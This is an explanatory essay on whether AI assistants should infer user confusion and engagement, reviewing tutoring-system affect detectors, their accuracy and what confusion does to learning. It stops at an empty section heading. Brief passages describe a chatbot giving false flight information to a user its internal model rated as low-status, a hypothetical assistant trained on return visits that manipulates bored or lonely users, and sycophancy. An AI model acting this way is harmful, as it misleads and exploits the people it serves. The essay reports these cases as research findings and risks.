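# Should AI assistants model user confusion and engagement, and at what cost?

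## What does it mean for a machine to model confusion and engagement?

An AI assistant models its user when it estimates something about them, such as what they know, want or feel, and it can use that estimate to shape its replies. Researchers who build computer tutors have worked for about two decades on estimating how users feel. General-purpose assistants could do the same, but in a much less structured setting, since people use them for anything from tax forms to travel plans.

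Suppose a first-time buyer asks an assistant what "amortization" means in a mortgage offer. The assistant replies with six paragraphs that define the term (paying off a loan in regular instalments, with interest taking up much of the early ones), give a formula, work through a schedule and warn about early repayment fees. The buyer replies "ok".

That reply could come from a buyer who understood, one who got lost at the formula and would rather not admit it, or one who got bored and stopped reading after two paragraphs. The buyer who understood needs nothing more. The lost buyer might want the idea again in plain words, with their own loan as the example, or a question about where the explanation went wrong. The bored buyer wanted one sentence, and a second explanation would make things worse. Offering to explain again helps the lost buyer but annoys the other two, so an assistant that guesses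 badly can do more harm than one that never guesses.

A user model is whatever a system represents about the person using it. A programmer can write one explicitly, as a list of skills with a probability beside each, but one can also exist in a neural network's internal state without anyone having intended it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time, though language models played the users in the test conversations, so real people would probably be harder to classify. The researchers also altered the user model to see how the chatbot's answers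 changed. It had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low in its internal state, it said that no direct flights existed.

Confusion and boredom can come and go within minutes, unlike lasting traits such as age and education. Researchers class them as affect, meaning a person's momentary feeling, including mixtures of feeling and thinking. In *I Feel Your Pain*, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues count both as such mixtures. Psychologists disagree about whether confusion is an emotion, so D'Mello and Jensen, in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, prefer the broader term "affective state".

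Confusion is noticing that one does not understand something, or that things do not fit together. A buyer who believes that amortization is a monthly fee is mistaken but not confused, so even a perfect confusion detector would miss them. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) defines frustration as arising from blocked goals and repeated failure. The paper uses this definition to test whether language models express frustration, but the definition also works for people. In D'Mello and Jensen's account, boredom indicates a problem with stimulation, whereas confusion indicates a problem with knowledge. *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2011) places these states on two scales, valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (how activated the person is). All three are unpleasant, but arousal is low in boredom, moderate in confusion and high in frustration.

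The source of a user's confusion also matters, because the chatbot itself may have caused it. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating conversations with chatbots, gives examples in which the chatbot invents facts about the user, words things strangely or contradicts itself. Encouragement to keep thinking may help a student puzzled by Newton's third law, but it would be slightly insulting to a user puzzled by a self-contradicting answer, because the fault is in the product.

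### Two meanings of engagement

"Engagement" has two meanings that often appear together. Task engagement is the attention and effort a person gives to a task. Baker and colleagues call a strong form of it engaged concentration, meaning focused attention and complete involvement. Product engagement is how long and how often someone uses a product, measured by things like session length, messages sent and return visits.

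Suppose the buyer had asked only for the first payment's due date, read it in a one-line answer and closed the window. They would have given the task all the attention it needed, but the product's log would show one message and a departure, about the lowest engagement it can record. The log would show much higher engagement for someone who sent forty messages because the assistant kept misreading a spreadsheet.

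Search companies ran into this problem years before chatbot developers did. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li and Tokuda (2009) observed that the industry generally treated a search without a click as a bad sign. They named the cases where the results page had already answered the question "good abandonment." Good and bad abandonment are hard to distinguish because, as *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, from Microsoft, explains, people who do nothing may have found what they needed or may have given up on a poor page. For *Leaving So Soon?*, researchers asked searchers why they had left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one departure in five had nothing to do with satisfaction.

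Both meanings appear in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It says it also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Returning is arguably better evidence of usefulness than a long session, but it is still product engagement, and people also return out of habit.

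Automatic measures can blur the two further. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), language models infer "engagement" partly from word counts, conversational turns per unit of time and the number of questions. The reliability scores for word count exceed 0.99, but words are easy to count consistently, and a longer message may not mean closer attention. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) comes closer to measuring task engagement because it classifies what people did with the content. Across 491,685 user turns in conversations with chatbots, 31.9% showed some cognitive engagement, and in 4.9% the user elaborated, tested, revised or extended an idea. An assistant that treated the absence of such effort as a warning sign would flag nearly every turn.

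### Four separate decisions

Deciding whether an assistant should model confusion involves four decisions. The first is whether to infer, which means estimating, for example, that the buyer is probably lost. The second is whether to respond by changing the reply because of that estimate. The third is whether to keep a record by storing the estimate for later, perhaps as a note that this person struggles with financial terms. The fourth is whether to train towards a target, which means adjusting the system so that future users more often reach a certain state or do a certain thing, such as understanding the answer or coming back tomorrow.

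Some existing models do something like inferring frustration from a voice without responding to it. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that accept audio, using synthetic speech in a mildly frustrated tone. In the two open-weight models, the frustration was present in the hidden states but faded towards the answer. None of the eight models reported the frustration unless the words were frustrated too.

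A model can also infer a user's state without keeping a record of it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate internal representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. These representations are mostly local, tracking whichever emotion helps predict the upcoming text rather than forming a lasting profile of the user. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's prompt remains readable in a model's activations for hundreds of tokens (word fragments) of the reply. A trace within one conversation is still very different from a stored customer record.

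An assistant can learn to respond to how users feel without an explicit detector. A company that trains its assistant by rewarding return visits may produce one that treats bored or lonely people in whatever way brings them back, even if nobody set out to measure boredom or loneliness. A ban on affect detectors would not prevent this.

A person can reasonably accept some of the four and reject others. The buyer might be glad of a plainer explanation but object to a stored note that they find loans confusing, because a lender might like to see it. Someone else might welcome the note, because it saves them from asking for short answers every time, but refuse any training meant to keep them talking. A developer might look for confusion in old transcripts to fix bad explanations, without having the assistant respond to it live. Responding also carries a risk of sycophancy, in which the assistant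 shifts what it says towards what will please the user.

### Why tutoring researchers turned to affect

Most of the evidence on responding to confusion comes from intelligent tutoring systems, programs that guide students as they work through a problem. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, list the parts that traditionally define one: a model of what experts in the subject know, a model of what the student knows so far, a teaching module that chooses the next hint or exercise, and an interface. The student model is a user model, but according to D'Mello and colleagues, these systems dealt only with cognition for roughly their first twenty years.

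The approach worked fairly well. Across 50 controlled evaluations, Kulik and Fletcher found a median improvement of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching, enough to lift a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) It proved difficult to improve on this by following the student's reasoning more closely. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a summary of Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, reports gains of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors, 0.76 for systems that help with each step, and 0.31 for systems that check only the final answer. Kulik and Fletcher note that, in the same review, systems that followed the student's work in units smaller than a step produced a gain of only 0.40.

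VanLehn calls this pattern the interaction plateau, because learning rises with interaction and then levels off. The evidence for it is mixed. In *The Interaction Plateau*, Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn tested the idea on 21 physics students and found something closer to a valley, with the step-by-step tutor marginally behind human tutors. Students using the step-by-step tutor also attempted fewer problems, and the researchers suspected that its interface took time to learn.

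The apparent plateau in models of knowledge strengthened the case for modeling affect, but it doesn't fully explain the interest, which Baker and colleagues trace to Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing*. They also describe emotion-sensing tutors from the early 2000s. *Recent Advances in Conversational Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Rus, D'Mello and colleagues, 2013) names affect-sensitive components, deeper dialogue and better sequencing of material as ways to widen what a tutor can adapt to. Affect is thought to influence learning indirectly. In D'Mello and colleagues' example, thoughts about failing take up working memory that an anxious student needs for the problem. A model that tracks only skills would record the wrong answer but not the reason for it.

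A tutoring system has advantages that a general assistant lacks. It has the correct answers, so it can compare a hesitant reply with the right one, and the course sets the goal. Students also take a test afterwards, which lets researchers detect when a sympathetic tutor has taught nothing, although Kulik and Fletcher found that results depend heavily on whether evaluators use a locally written test or a standardised one. A mortgage buyer who asks an assistant about a loan takes no such test. The buyer may want to understand the loan or only to fill in a box on a form, and the assistant's developer may have little information beyond ratings and return visits.

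### How to read the scores

An affect detector is a program that estimates a person's affect from signals such as face, voice, text or clicks. As D'Mello and Jensen point out, affective states cannot be measured directly, so researchers usually count confusion as real when a trained observer or the learner reported it.

If 100 of 1,000 messages come from confused users, the base rate, meaning how often the state occurs in the population, is 10%. A detector that raises 150 alarms, 60 of them correct, has a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 40% and a recall (the share of true cases it catches) of 60%. F1 combines the two into one number that stays low if either is low, in this case 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48. Plain accuracy is misleading here because the detector classifies 87% of the messages correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would classify 90%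 correctly.

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random confused message above a random unconfused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Unlike AUC, precision depends on the base rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages came from confused users, about one in nine of the detector's alarms would be correct, assuming the same recall and false alarm rate.

To measure learning, researchers often report the normalised gain, the share of the available improvement that a student achieved. Hausmann and colleagues compute it as (post − pre) / (100% − pre), where "pre" and "post" are the test scores before and after tutoring. A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, and so does one who goes from 80% to 90%.

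## How accurately do tutoring systems detect confusion and boredom?

Detectors of confusion and boredom usually do only a little better than guessing in real classrooms, with AUCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5). Detectors are somewhat better at recognizing delight, or that a student has stopped working, because both look quite different from ordinary work at a computer. All of these scores depend on who judged whether a student was confused, and people often disagree about that.

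### How researchers build a detector

Building a detector takes labelled examples, features, a classifier and a test. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues describe all four in detail in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-enabled Classrooms* (2016). They studied 137 students, mostly aged 13 to 15, who played Physics Playground in their school's computer lab. In the game, players draw ramps, levers and pendulums to get a ball to a balloon. A cheap webcam on each computer filmed the students' faces.

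A label records what state a student was in at a given moment. Researchers usually get labels by asking the students, by sending trained observers into the classroom, or by asking judges to watch video afterwards. Bosch and colleagues used observers, who followed a procedure called BROMP (the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol). An observer watches one student with side glances for up to 20 seconds, notes the first state that shows, and moves on to the next student in a fixed order, so that the most dramatic students don't get all the attention. The judgement draws on the student's face, posture and talk, and on how the game is going. Observers must first reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified observer. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

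Over two days the observers recorded 1,767 states. Engaged concentration made up 77.6% of them, frustration 13.5%, boredom 4.3%, delight 2.3%, and confusion 2.3%, or only about 40 observations.

Features are the numbers that a program calculates from the raw signal. In this study, commercial software estimated the head's position and the likelihood of 19 facial movements, such as a lowered brow, in each frame of video. The researchers summarised each estimate over the few seconds before an observation and added a measure of body movement. They had to discard about a third of the observations because the software could not find a face when students turned away, covered their faces or moved too fast.

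A classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which label. Bosch and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each state and tried 14 algorithms. Confusion was so rare that a classifier might have learned never to predict it, so they balanced the training data by removing common cases or generating synthetic rare ones. They left the test data unchanged.

Finally, they trained each classifier on data from two thirds of the students and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 150 random splits. They kept the two groups separate because a classifier tested on students from its training data might identify the student instead of detecting confusion. The published scores come from the best algorithm and time window for each state, so they are probably slightly too high.

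### Whose label is right?

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so its score measures agreement with the labellers. If the labellers were wrong or guessing, a high score would be weak evidence that the system detects confusion or boredom accurately.

People find it hard to label states such as confusion and boredom from short clips. Hoque, Kaliouby and Picard (2009) had recordings of people using an intelligent tutor. Participants, their peers and trained judges agreed well about confusion, boredom and several other states when they saw the full 30 minutes of video for each person. When coders saw only 8-second clips, their agreement fell below chance. Face-based detectors typically use windows of about that length. The classroom observers could also see the game and the rest of the room, so the webcam detector had to reproduce judgements based partly on information missing from its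 video.

Training helps people agree when they label learners' emotions. AutoTutor is a tutoring system that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. After a session, its developers asked the learner, another student and two trained judges to rate how the learner had felt at each point. The trained judges were the most consistent, and classifiers that learned from their labels outperformed those that learned from the learners' own. The judges may have been right more often, or they may just have applied the same rules every time, which would make their labels easier for a program to learn even if they were wrong.

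*Says Who?*, by Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, compared observers' labels with students' own reports for 124 middle-school students playing Crystal Island, a science game about tracing the source of an outbreak. BROMP observers watched the class, while a character in the game texted students to ask how they felt. The observers recorded concentration 82% of the time, boredom 5% and confusion 7%. The students reported being focused 29% of the time, bored 32% and confused 13%.

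Some of this gap may come from timing, because the game mostly asked its question when students reached certain milestones. But other studies show a similar split. *A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (D'Mello, 2013) combined 24 studies with 1,740 students. Engagement was consistently common, while the frequency of boredom and confusion varied a lot. Who judged the students' emotional states, and whether the study took place in a classroom or a laboratory, explained more of the variation than the type of technology or the length of the session.

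Zambrano and colleagues then trained one set of detectors on each kind of label, using the same game logs. Both confusion detectors had an AUC of 0.67, but their outputs on the same 15,964 clips of play were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The correlation between the two boredom detectors was also low, at 0.09. Two weak detectors of the same state would also disagree often, so the difference in labels may not explain all of the disagreement. Still, a school that replaced one confusion detector with the other would send help to quite different students, and it could not tell this from the published AUCs.

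Zambrano and colleagues think a student's self-report and an observer's label can differ without either being wrong. A student with no interest in microbiology may work steadily and look focused while feeling bored. Another may be visibly frustrated before noticing it. Self-reports can also be inaccurate, because students may want to look good, pick any answer to dismiss the question, or be unable to name what they feel. Observers can miss feelings that students hide from their classmates. People in different cultures also show and read emotion differently, so BROMP's users draw up a separate coding scheme for each country.

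### Accuracy by signal

AutoTutor's developers tried to recognise students' emotions from features of the conversation alone. Their best classifier chose correctly among boredom, confusion, flow (deep absorption), frustration and a neutral state 42% of the time, against 20% by chance. Without the neutral state it reached 54%, against 25% by chance. When the classifiers only had to tell one state from neutral, where guessing would give 50%, they were right 68% of the time for confusion, 69% for boredom, 71% for flow and 78% for frustration. A working tutor would rarely face such an easy choice, since it would also need to tell confusion from boredom. The classifiers agreed with the human raters about as well as the untrained raters did, but less well than the trained judges did.

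**Speech.** ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that students talk to, detects disengagement and uncertainty from the sound of an answer, its words and its place in the dialogue. In *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts to User Affective States*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) report F-measures (another name for F1) of 69% for disengagement and 68% for uncertainty, which they consider comparable to the best detectors elsewhere. These figures are for earlier versions of the detectors, because the researchers had not yet labelled the data needed to check the deployed versions. Uncertainty also differs slightly from confusion, since a student who answers "gravity" in a questioning tone may be right and merely unsure.

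F-measures are hard to interpret without a base rate, and Litman and Forbes-Riley don't report one alongside theirs. A program that flagged every answer as uncertain would have an F1 of 67% if half the answers were uncertain, but only 18% if one in ten were. A score of 68% could therefore be impressive or barely better than flagging every answer.

**Face.** Bosch and colleagues' webcam detectors had an AUC of 0.649 for confusion, 0.610 for boredom, 0.631 for frustration, 0.679 for engagement, 0.867 for delight and 0.816 for off-task behaviour. The differences make sense given what the camera recorded. Average cheek movement on delighted faces differed from that on other faces by more than two standard deviations. Confused students turned their heads and moved their brows and lips more than others, but no feature differed by much more than 0.4 standard deviations. Engaged faces were mostly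 neutral, and no feature differed from other faces by even 0.2 standard deviations.

Boredom seems especially hard to detect. Bosch and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory study of people learning to program, in which a face detector beat chance by 22.1% for confusion but only 3.8% for boredom. They also describe a finding that people smiled in only 10% of cases when acting frustrated but in 90% when really frustrated, so detectors trained on actors may misread real frustration.

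Sensor-free detection uses only logged actions, such as answers, pauses and requests for hints. It matters most for text assistants, which usually have no camera. D'Mello and Jensen describe detectors that Pardos and colleagues trained for ASSISTments, a mathematics tutor, using observers' labels for 229 students. The detectors for boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration scored between 0.632 and 0.678 on a measure similar to AUC. The detectors for going off task and for "gaming the system" (exploiting the software to get answers without learning the material) did much better, at 0.802 to 0.819.

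Detection remains difficult even with much larger datasets. In work that D'Mello and Jensen also describe, Hutt and colleagues collected 133,966 self-reports from 69,174 students on Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform. They predicted 18 states from 22 general features, such as pausing a video or taking a quiz. The correlation between prediction and report averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness.

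With small datasets, results can be erratic. In *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment*, Harrison, Wixon and colleagues asked 85 students using another mathematics tutor, MathSpring, to rate their interest, confidence, excitement and frustration. They did not model confusion or boredom. Their best model predicted whether a student was at least somewhat interested, with an AUC of 0.75. For frustration, the AUC was 0.53 for predicting whether students were at least somewhat frustrated, and 0.39, worse than guessing, for predicting whether they were frustrated at all. The frustration models had only 129 reports to learn from.

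The highest score for detecting boredom among these studies is 0.80, from a Crystal Island detector that used only logs and was trained on observers' labels. The version trained on students' own reports scored 0.67. Observers may find boredom easiest to notice when a student has stopped doing much, which the logs would also show.

A detector that is unreliable at any single moment can still be informative over months of work, because averaging cancels many of the individual errors. Pardos and colleagues ran their ASSISTments detectors on old logs from 1,393 other students and found that the estimated states and behaviours correlated with standardised test scores, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.45 in magnitude. San Pedro and colleagues used the same detectors on logs from 3,707 students, and the estimates helped predict who went to college several years later. A developer could use such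 estimates to learn which lesson tends to confuse people, even if the detector were too unreliable to decide when to interrupt a particular student.

### What combining signals adds

In *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, Bosch, Chen and colleagues found that combining faces and logs from the Physics Playground data was, on average, only slightly more accurate than using faces alone. On cases where both signals were available, the average AUC across five states was 0.667 for faces, 0.574 for logs and 0.671 for the better way of combining them. The gain was larger for confusion, where logs (0.600) did better than faces (0.573) and merging the features of both raised the score to 0.663.

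The small average gain is typical. Bosch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 90 systems in which combining signals improved accuracy by a median of 6.6% over the best single signal. The gain was about a third as large for natural expressions as for acted ones.

Combining face and log data did increase coverage. The face detectors worked in 65% of cases and the combined ones in 98%, because they could use the logs when the camera could not detect the student's face. But the added cases were mostly harder to classify. The combined detectors averaged 0.694 when a face was visible and 0.583 when it was not.

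How moments are chosen for labeling can affect measured accuracy more than the number of signals does. Bosch and colleagues describe an earlier system that combined conversation, posture and facial expressions. When raters had to label a learner every 20 seconds, the best single signal gave a kappa of 0.220 and the combination gave 0.288. When raters could choose which moments to label, a single signal gave 0.374 and the combination raised that only to 0.391. Raters presumably chose moments when the feeling was obvious, but a live detector also has to handle the less obvious ones.

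The two Physics Playground papers also show how unstable these scores are. The face detector for confusion scores 0.649 in one and 0.573 in the other, although both scores come from the same classroom. The papers use different tests and slightly different sets of cases. Only about 35 observations of confusion remained after face-tracking failures, so these small differences could easily move the score that far.

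### New days, new schools and other students

A detector is of little use if it works only for the class it was trained on. Bosch and colleagues always tested theirs on new students, and they also tested it on a different day from the one it was trained on. In the different-day test, its score for confusion fell from 0.665 to 0.639, and its score for boredom stayed at about 0.575. This was encouraging because detectors based on heart rate or skin conductance had tended to get worse from one day to the next.

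Results across class periods were more mixed. Averaged over all states, detection scores fell by less than 2 percentage points, which the researchers count as a success. But the scores for confusion (0.649 to 0.590) and boredom (0.610 to 0.579), the two states of most interest here, fell the most. All the data came from two days in one school, and the researchers did not test whether the results hold for other schools, ages or seasons.

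Bosch and colleagues tested their detectors across gender and ethnicity. Detectors trained on one gender did as well on the other as on their own (0.730 against 0.724 on average). Researchers judged ethnicity from the videos. Oddly, a confusion detector trained on white students scored 0.673 on other white students and 0.766 on students who were not white. Bosch and colleagues attribute this to differences in how often each group was confused. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since observers probably saw confusion only about a dozen times among the students who were not white.

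Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014) give the clearest warning that affect detectors can lack population validity, meaning that a model built on one population may not work for another. According to a summary by Bosch and colleagues, log-based detectors trained on urban, suburban and rural students together had an average AUC of 0.65. Detectors trained on one group and tested on another averaged 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

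Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) grouped the 69,174 Algebra Nation students by demographics and by how they used the platform. Models trained on one group did about as well on the others, and training a separate model for each group helped only slightly. According to D'Mello and Jensen, models trained on algebra students also worked for 28,458 geometry students on the same platform.

The two results clearly differ in the amount of data behind them, and the Algebra Nation features were deliberately general. Groups of users on one platform may also differ less than city and country schools do. Whatever the explanation, a developer cannot assume that a detector will transfer to new groups of users. A general assistant's users are also far more varied than the people in any of these studies. They include adults and children, experts and beginners, and people writing in a second language.

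Even a detector that transfers well, as measured by AUC, may be less useful for one group than for another. In Physics Playground, observers recorded confusion in 3.0% of their observations of girls and 1.1% of their observations of boys. They recorded frustration in 17.5% for girls and 7.4% for boys. The girls may have been confused more often or may just have shown it more. If a detector had the same recall and false alarm rate for both groups, a smaller share of its alarms about boys would be correct.

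### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a student is confused in 100 of 1,000 turns of conversation with a tutor. A detector somewhat better than the classroom confusion detectors above might catch 70% of the confused turns and wrongly flag 30% of the others. It would flag 70 confused turns and 270 others, so only 21% of its 340 flags would be correct.

Alarms that are right about 20% of the time are still twice as good as picking turns at random, which would be right 10% of the time. But if the tutor offered a new explanation at every alarm, about four out of five offers would go to students who were not confused.

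The base rate itself depends on who does the labelling. Here is the same detector with the rates of confusion from the two classroom games:

| How often students are confused | Alarms per 1,000 turns | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.7% (observers, Physics Playground, where a face was visible) | 311 | 19 | 6% |
| 6.6% (observers, Crystal Island) | 326 | 46 | 14% |
| 10% (the example above) | 340 | 70 | 21% |
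| 13.4% (students' own reports, Crystal Island) | 354 | 94 | 27% |

The real detectors did worse than this. Bosch and colleagues' confusion detector caught 41.5% of the confused cases and wrongly flagged 25.1% of the rest. If 27 of 1,000 observations were of confused students, it would flag about 255 observations, and 11 of those flags, or roughly 4%, would be correct. Their boredom detector would flag about 370 of 1,000 observations, 24 of them (6%) correctly. A flag from either detector is only about one and a half times as likely to be correct as a random pick.

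A developer can reduce a detector's false alarms by requiring a higher score before it raises an alarm. If the scores of confused and unconfused turns in the original example follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 10% would reduce recall from 70% to about 41%. The tutor would raise 131 alarms instead of 340, and 31% of them would be correct, but it would miss 59 of the 100 confused turns.

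## Does confusion help or harm learning?

People who work through their confusion tend to learn more than people who stay confused. It is much less clear whether confusion itself causes learning, because researchers can give people a lesson meant to confuse them but can't control whether it does.

### Why getting stuck might help

In *Confusion*, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) imagine a student who believes, as many people do, that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The student watches a simulation in which an elephant and a pebble fall from a skyscraper and land together, and reaches an impasse, where their current beliefs no longer let them go on. In a theory that goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, this clash draws attention to the faulty belief, and the student reasons and revises their beliefs until they fit what they saw. D'Mello and Graesser regard confusion as the feeling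 that accompanies the clash. They credit the learning to the thinking that follows, so a student who feels confused and moves on without that thinking should gain nothing.

Some evidence from human tutoring fits this theory. D'Mello and Graesser describe VanLehn and colleagues' analysis of physics tutoring, in which students rarely learned a concept unless they first reached an impasse, whatever the tutor explained. Even a good explanation may not help a student who hasn't yet run into the problem it addresses.

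D'Mello and Graesser also propose a "zone of optimal confusion", with limits on the size of the mismatch and the time spent on it. People overlook a mismatch that is too small, and one that is too large bewilders them. A learner who stops thinking about it at once does no useful work, while one who stays stuck for too long becomes frustrated and eventually bored. Nobody has measured where these limits lie, and they probably vary with the person and the task, so programmers can't yet use the theory to decide when a tutor should step in.

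D'Mello and colleagues call confusion productive if it concerns the material, the learner works on it and can resolve it, and help is available when needed. For example, someone taking out a mortgage could be productively confused about why the early payments are mostly interest. If they are confused because the assistant used "principal" in two senses, the confusion isn't productive, since resolving it teaches them nothing about loans.

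Lessons can also cause unproductive confusion. Doddannara, Gowda and colleagues compared 21 lessons in an algebra tutor in *Exploring the relationships between design, students' affective states, and disengaged behaviors*. Students were much more confused in lessons whose problems contained more text unrelated to the mathematics (a correlation of 0.79), although designers may have written longer stories for harder topics.

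### The contradiction experiments

*Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known test of the theory, a pair of experiments with 63 and 76 learners. Each learner discussed descriptions of scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, and tried to spot flaws in the research. One description was of a study of a diet pill that supposedly caused dramatic weight loss, and learners had to decide whether the study had a suitable control group.

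In the control condition, the tutor and student characters both gave correct opinions. In the other conditions, only the tutor was right, only the student was right, or neither was. The learner then had to give their own opinion. According to Mempowered's *Desirable difficulty for effective learning*, a blog summary of the work, the first experiment produced little confusion. In the second, the characters therefore agreed at first and disagreed later, and some learners then received a text to help them resolve the issue.

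The researchers measured confusion by asking learners about it and by checking their answers to questions that came right after a contradiction. The answers were more informative, because learners were reluctant to admit confusion. The researchers measured learning with multiple-choice tests and with transfer tests, in which learners looked for flaws in studies they had not seen before.

The contradictions made learners more confused but did not improve learning by themselves. Learners who were not confused by a contradiction scored about the same as the control condition, while those who were confused scored substantially higher. D'Mello and Graesser report a similar result from an experiment in which the tutor told learners that their correct answers were wrong. The false feedback improved learning only for those who said it had confused them.

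### Did the confusion do it?

The experimenters randomly assigned learners to see a contradiction, but they lost the protection of random assignment once they sorted learners by whether it confused them. An attentive learner is more likely both to notice that two characters disagree and to do well on a test. A commentary from Boise State Public Radio (2015) raises a related possibility, that confusion is only a sign that an important mental process has taken place.

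In both this alternative and the theory, students learn from the thinking, but the two differ on whether a tutor should try to confuse people. If confusion is only a sign that a student was already thinking hard, then confusing an inattentive student may not help them.

A smaller follow-up shows how much can depend on the sorting. Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the procedure with 32 undergraduates and two student characters, one female and one male, instead of a tutor and a student. Every learner had one conversation in each of the four conditions. Test scores did not differ reliably between conditions. The researchers then divided the conversations into those with more and less reported confusion, and looked at how often learners found the flaw in a new but similar study:

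| What the characters said | Found the flaw, less confused | Found the flaw, more confused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right (control) | 57% | 27% |
| Female right, male wrong | 53% | 65% |
| Female wrong, male right | 47% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 50% | 22% |

Among the more confused learners, hearing a disagreement seems to have more than doubled the success rate, but the control rate of 27% is only 3 of 11 cases. The less confused control cases succeeded 57% of the time, not far below the best result for confused learners who heard a disagreement.

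One possible explanation is fairly simple: the agreement and disagreement conditions may confuse different people. Someone who is confused when both characters agree on the right answer is probably struggling with the topic, while a disagreement can also confuse people who are following well. The "more confused" column would then contain stronger performances in the disagreement rows than in the control row, even if confusion had no effect.

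The statistical support is also weak. The test of whether confusion changed the effect of the contradictions gave a p-value of 0.067, above the usual 0.05 cut-off, and the pattern did not appear on a harder transfer test. Still, the lack of an overall benefit doesn't refute the theory. Reported confusion rose only from 11% of ratings in the control condition to 16% at most, so a real benefit for the few extra people who became confused could easily be too diluted to show up in the average.

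### What happens across many studies

Most of the other evidence is correlational. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?*, reviewed 39 studies that compared students' states while using educational software with outside measures such as tests, grades and college enrolment. Some studies found different results for different outcomes or conditions, so they count in two columns here:

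| State | Studies | Any positive link | Any negative link | No link at all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engagement | 26 | 19 | 0 | 7 |
| Confusion | 20 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Boredom | 22 | 5 | 12 | 9 |

Such counts treat small and large studies alike, but the review's more formal statistical models gave the same overall results. Engagement, meaning engagement with the task, is the only one of the four states whose links all point in the same direction. A designer who knew only that a student was confused could not predict from this evidence whether the student would do better or worse.

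How long the confusion lasts explains some of the disagreement. The review describes a study of programming students by Lee and colleagues, in which confusion went with better learning when it was followed by at least 40 seconds without confusion, and with worse learning when it lasted at least a minute, which is not long to be stuck on a program. Lee and colleagues counted students as confused when they made repeated errors, so it is not surprising that students who kept making errors did worse.

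D'Mello and Graesser found a similar split with a different measure. They asked people to work out why devices such as doorbells had stopped working, then to rate their own confusion second by second from a video of their faces. People whose confusion peaked and then fell understood the devices better afterwards than people whose confusion kept slowly rising. But people who are good at understanding devices would also resolve their confusion sooner, so this too may partly reflect ability.

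The link between confusion and learning can also change when students get scaffolding (temporary support such as hints and explanations). In one mathematics tutor, confusion was associated with better outcomes during scaffolding and worse outcomes without it. In a programming study, confusion was associated with worse outcomes during scaffolding and had no link to outcomes without it. In both studies, boredom was associated with worse outcomes when students worked unaided and better outcomes when they had help. Perhaps the students who found the help boring didn't need it, but the reviewers found no direct evidence for this.

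The setting also matters. Of the eight studies that linked confusion to worse outcomes, seven took place in classrooms. The laboratory studies usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes, involved university students and ended with an immediate test. Many of the classroom studies followed younger students for months or years, which gave unresolved confusion more time to harm learning. The contradiction experiments were laboratory studies, so their results may overstate the benefits of confusion in schools.

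Boredom has negative links in 12 of 22 studies, compared with 6 of 20 for frustration. It also has more positive links, so its effect is no more consistent. Frustration is rare, which makes any effect hard to detect. Boredom may do some of its harm by leading students to avoid the work that would teach them. Doddannara and colleagues cite research on two programs in which boredom preceded gaming the system.

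A difficult lesson can be good even if the students it confuses most learn least. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) studied erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing mistakes, and concluded that learning from them may be inherently more confusing and frustrating than ordinary problem solving. Yet Karumbaiah and colleagues report that, in this line of research, students who showed more confusion and frustration combined learned less. Both findings make sense if confusion is a side effect of useful difficulty.

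### When should a tutor step in?

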